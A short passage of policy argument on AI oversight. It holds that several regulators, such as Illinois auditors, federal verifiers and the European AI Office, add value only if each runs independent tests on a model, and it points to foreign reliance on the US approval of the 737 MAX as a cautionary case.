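A second regulator that runs its own tests is valuable even if the first becomes less careful. One that relies on the first regulator's report helps little at best, and can leave the public worse off than if there were only one regulator. Countries that relied on the American approval of the 737 MAX were close to this situation. Illinois auditors, federal verifiers and the European AI Office could end up in it too if they all rely on the same documents from the developer. Their overlap would be much more useful if each ran some of its own tests on the model.
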